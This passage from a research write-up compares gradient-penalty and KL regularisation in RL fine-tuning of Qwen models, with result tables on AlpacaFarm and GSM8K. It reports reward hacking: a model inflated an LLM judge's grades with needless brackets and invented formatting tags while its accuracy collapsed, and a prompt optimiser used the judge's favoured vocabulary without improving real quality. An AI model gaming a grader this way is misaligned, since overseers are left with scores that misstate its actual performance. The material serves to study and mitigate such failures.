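They then tested the explicit gradient penalty on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of everyday instructions, with Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward models and also judged the final answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference answer.

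| Training method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The gradient penalty was best at every model size. Its lead over the KL penalty was largest for the 3B model, at 59.2% against 52.8%, but the researchers report no spread between repeated runs for that size. For the 1.5B model, they ran the whole procedure three times, including reward model training. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points, but reference resets did best in one run, with 42.4% against 40.2% for the gradient penalty.

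#### Experiments with a model as judge

The largest effects occurred on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In one setting, a program checked the final answer against the correct one. In the other, Qwen 2.5 1.5B was given the correct answer and graded each solution from 1 to 5, but it often made mistakes. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the trained models actually solved. The 0.5B results after training are averages over three runs.

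| Training method | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without regularisation, the 1.5B model's accuracy collapsed to 1.9%, far below its starting level. Models in these experiments learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented the collapse, but the model solved only 55.5% of problems, compared with 67.8% under the gradient penalty. For the 0.5B model, the gap between the two penalties was 16.8 percentage points, much larger than the variation between runs.

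Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either penalty for the mathematics experiments, so a better-chosen KL penalty might have narrowed the gap. The gradient penalty also helped when a program checked the answers, even though the reward for correctness then can't contain the sharp errors that the theory describes. The researchers explain that the unregularised 0.5B model had optimised too much for an easier reward for correct formatting. Part of the benefit may therefore come from more stable training rather than from a more accurate reward.

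### Flat but wrong peaks

The main objection is that a smooth score can still be wrong. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points for every word, whatever the word contributes. One more word hardly changes the score, so there is no sharp peak. But 400 unnecessary words add 4 points, enough for the reward model to predict that 98% of annotators would prefer the longer of two equally good answers. A consistency penalty would not remove this error if the paraphrases were about as long as the originals.

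Ackermann and colleagues concede that their penalty may favour a flat but wrong peak over a steeper one that reflects real quality, and could then even cause reward hacking. The gradient would also stay small while quality declined, so its size would be a misleading warning signal. They did not observe this in their experiments and know of no reward model that behaves this way, but they advise anyone using the method in a new setting to consider the possibility.

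Smoothness also guarantees little about answers far from the training data. Suppose the learned score and true quality each change by at most 1 point per unit of distance and agree at some training answer. They can then differ by at most 0.2 points at a distance of 0.1 from that answer, but by up to 20 points at a distance of 10. Optimisation can move a policy that far, as the overrated answers in the study by Bukharin and colleagues show. A KL penalty discourages such moves, but the gradient penalty does not limit how far the policy moves from the starting model.

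One result suggests that the policy need not end up producing answers that the reward model scores unreliably. In a summarisation experiment with a 0.5B model, a strong gradient penalty reduced the reward model's preference loss on the policy's answers below its initial value. The KL penalty and resets did not. This result comes from one small model and one task.

Staying close to the starting model isn't a complete defence either. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a theoretical paper without new experiments on language models, Wahi (2026) points out that a reward model's errors may lie near the starting policy as well as far from it. The paper quotes a bound showing that keeping the best of n answers shifts the policy's answers by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.2 for n = 64. Selection within this limit is still enough to raise the frequency of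 the formatting quirk from 1% to 47%.

Wahi also describes a deployed system in which the optimiser changed only the prompt. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the share of explanations that the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Detecting that the improvement was not real required a measure of quality separate from the judge's score.
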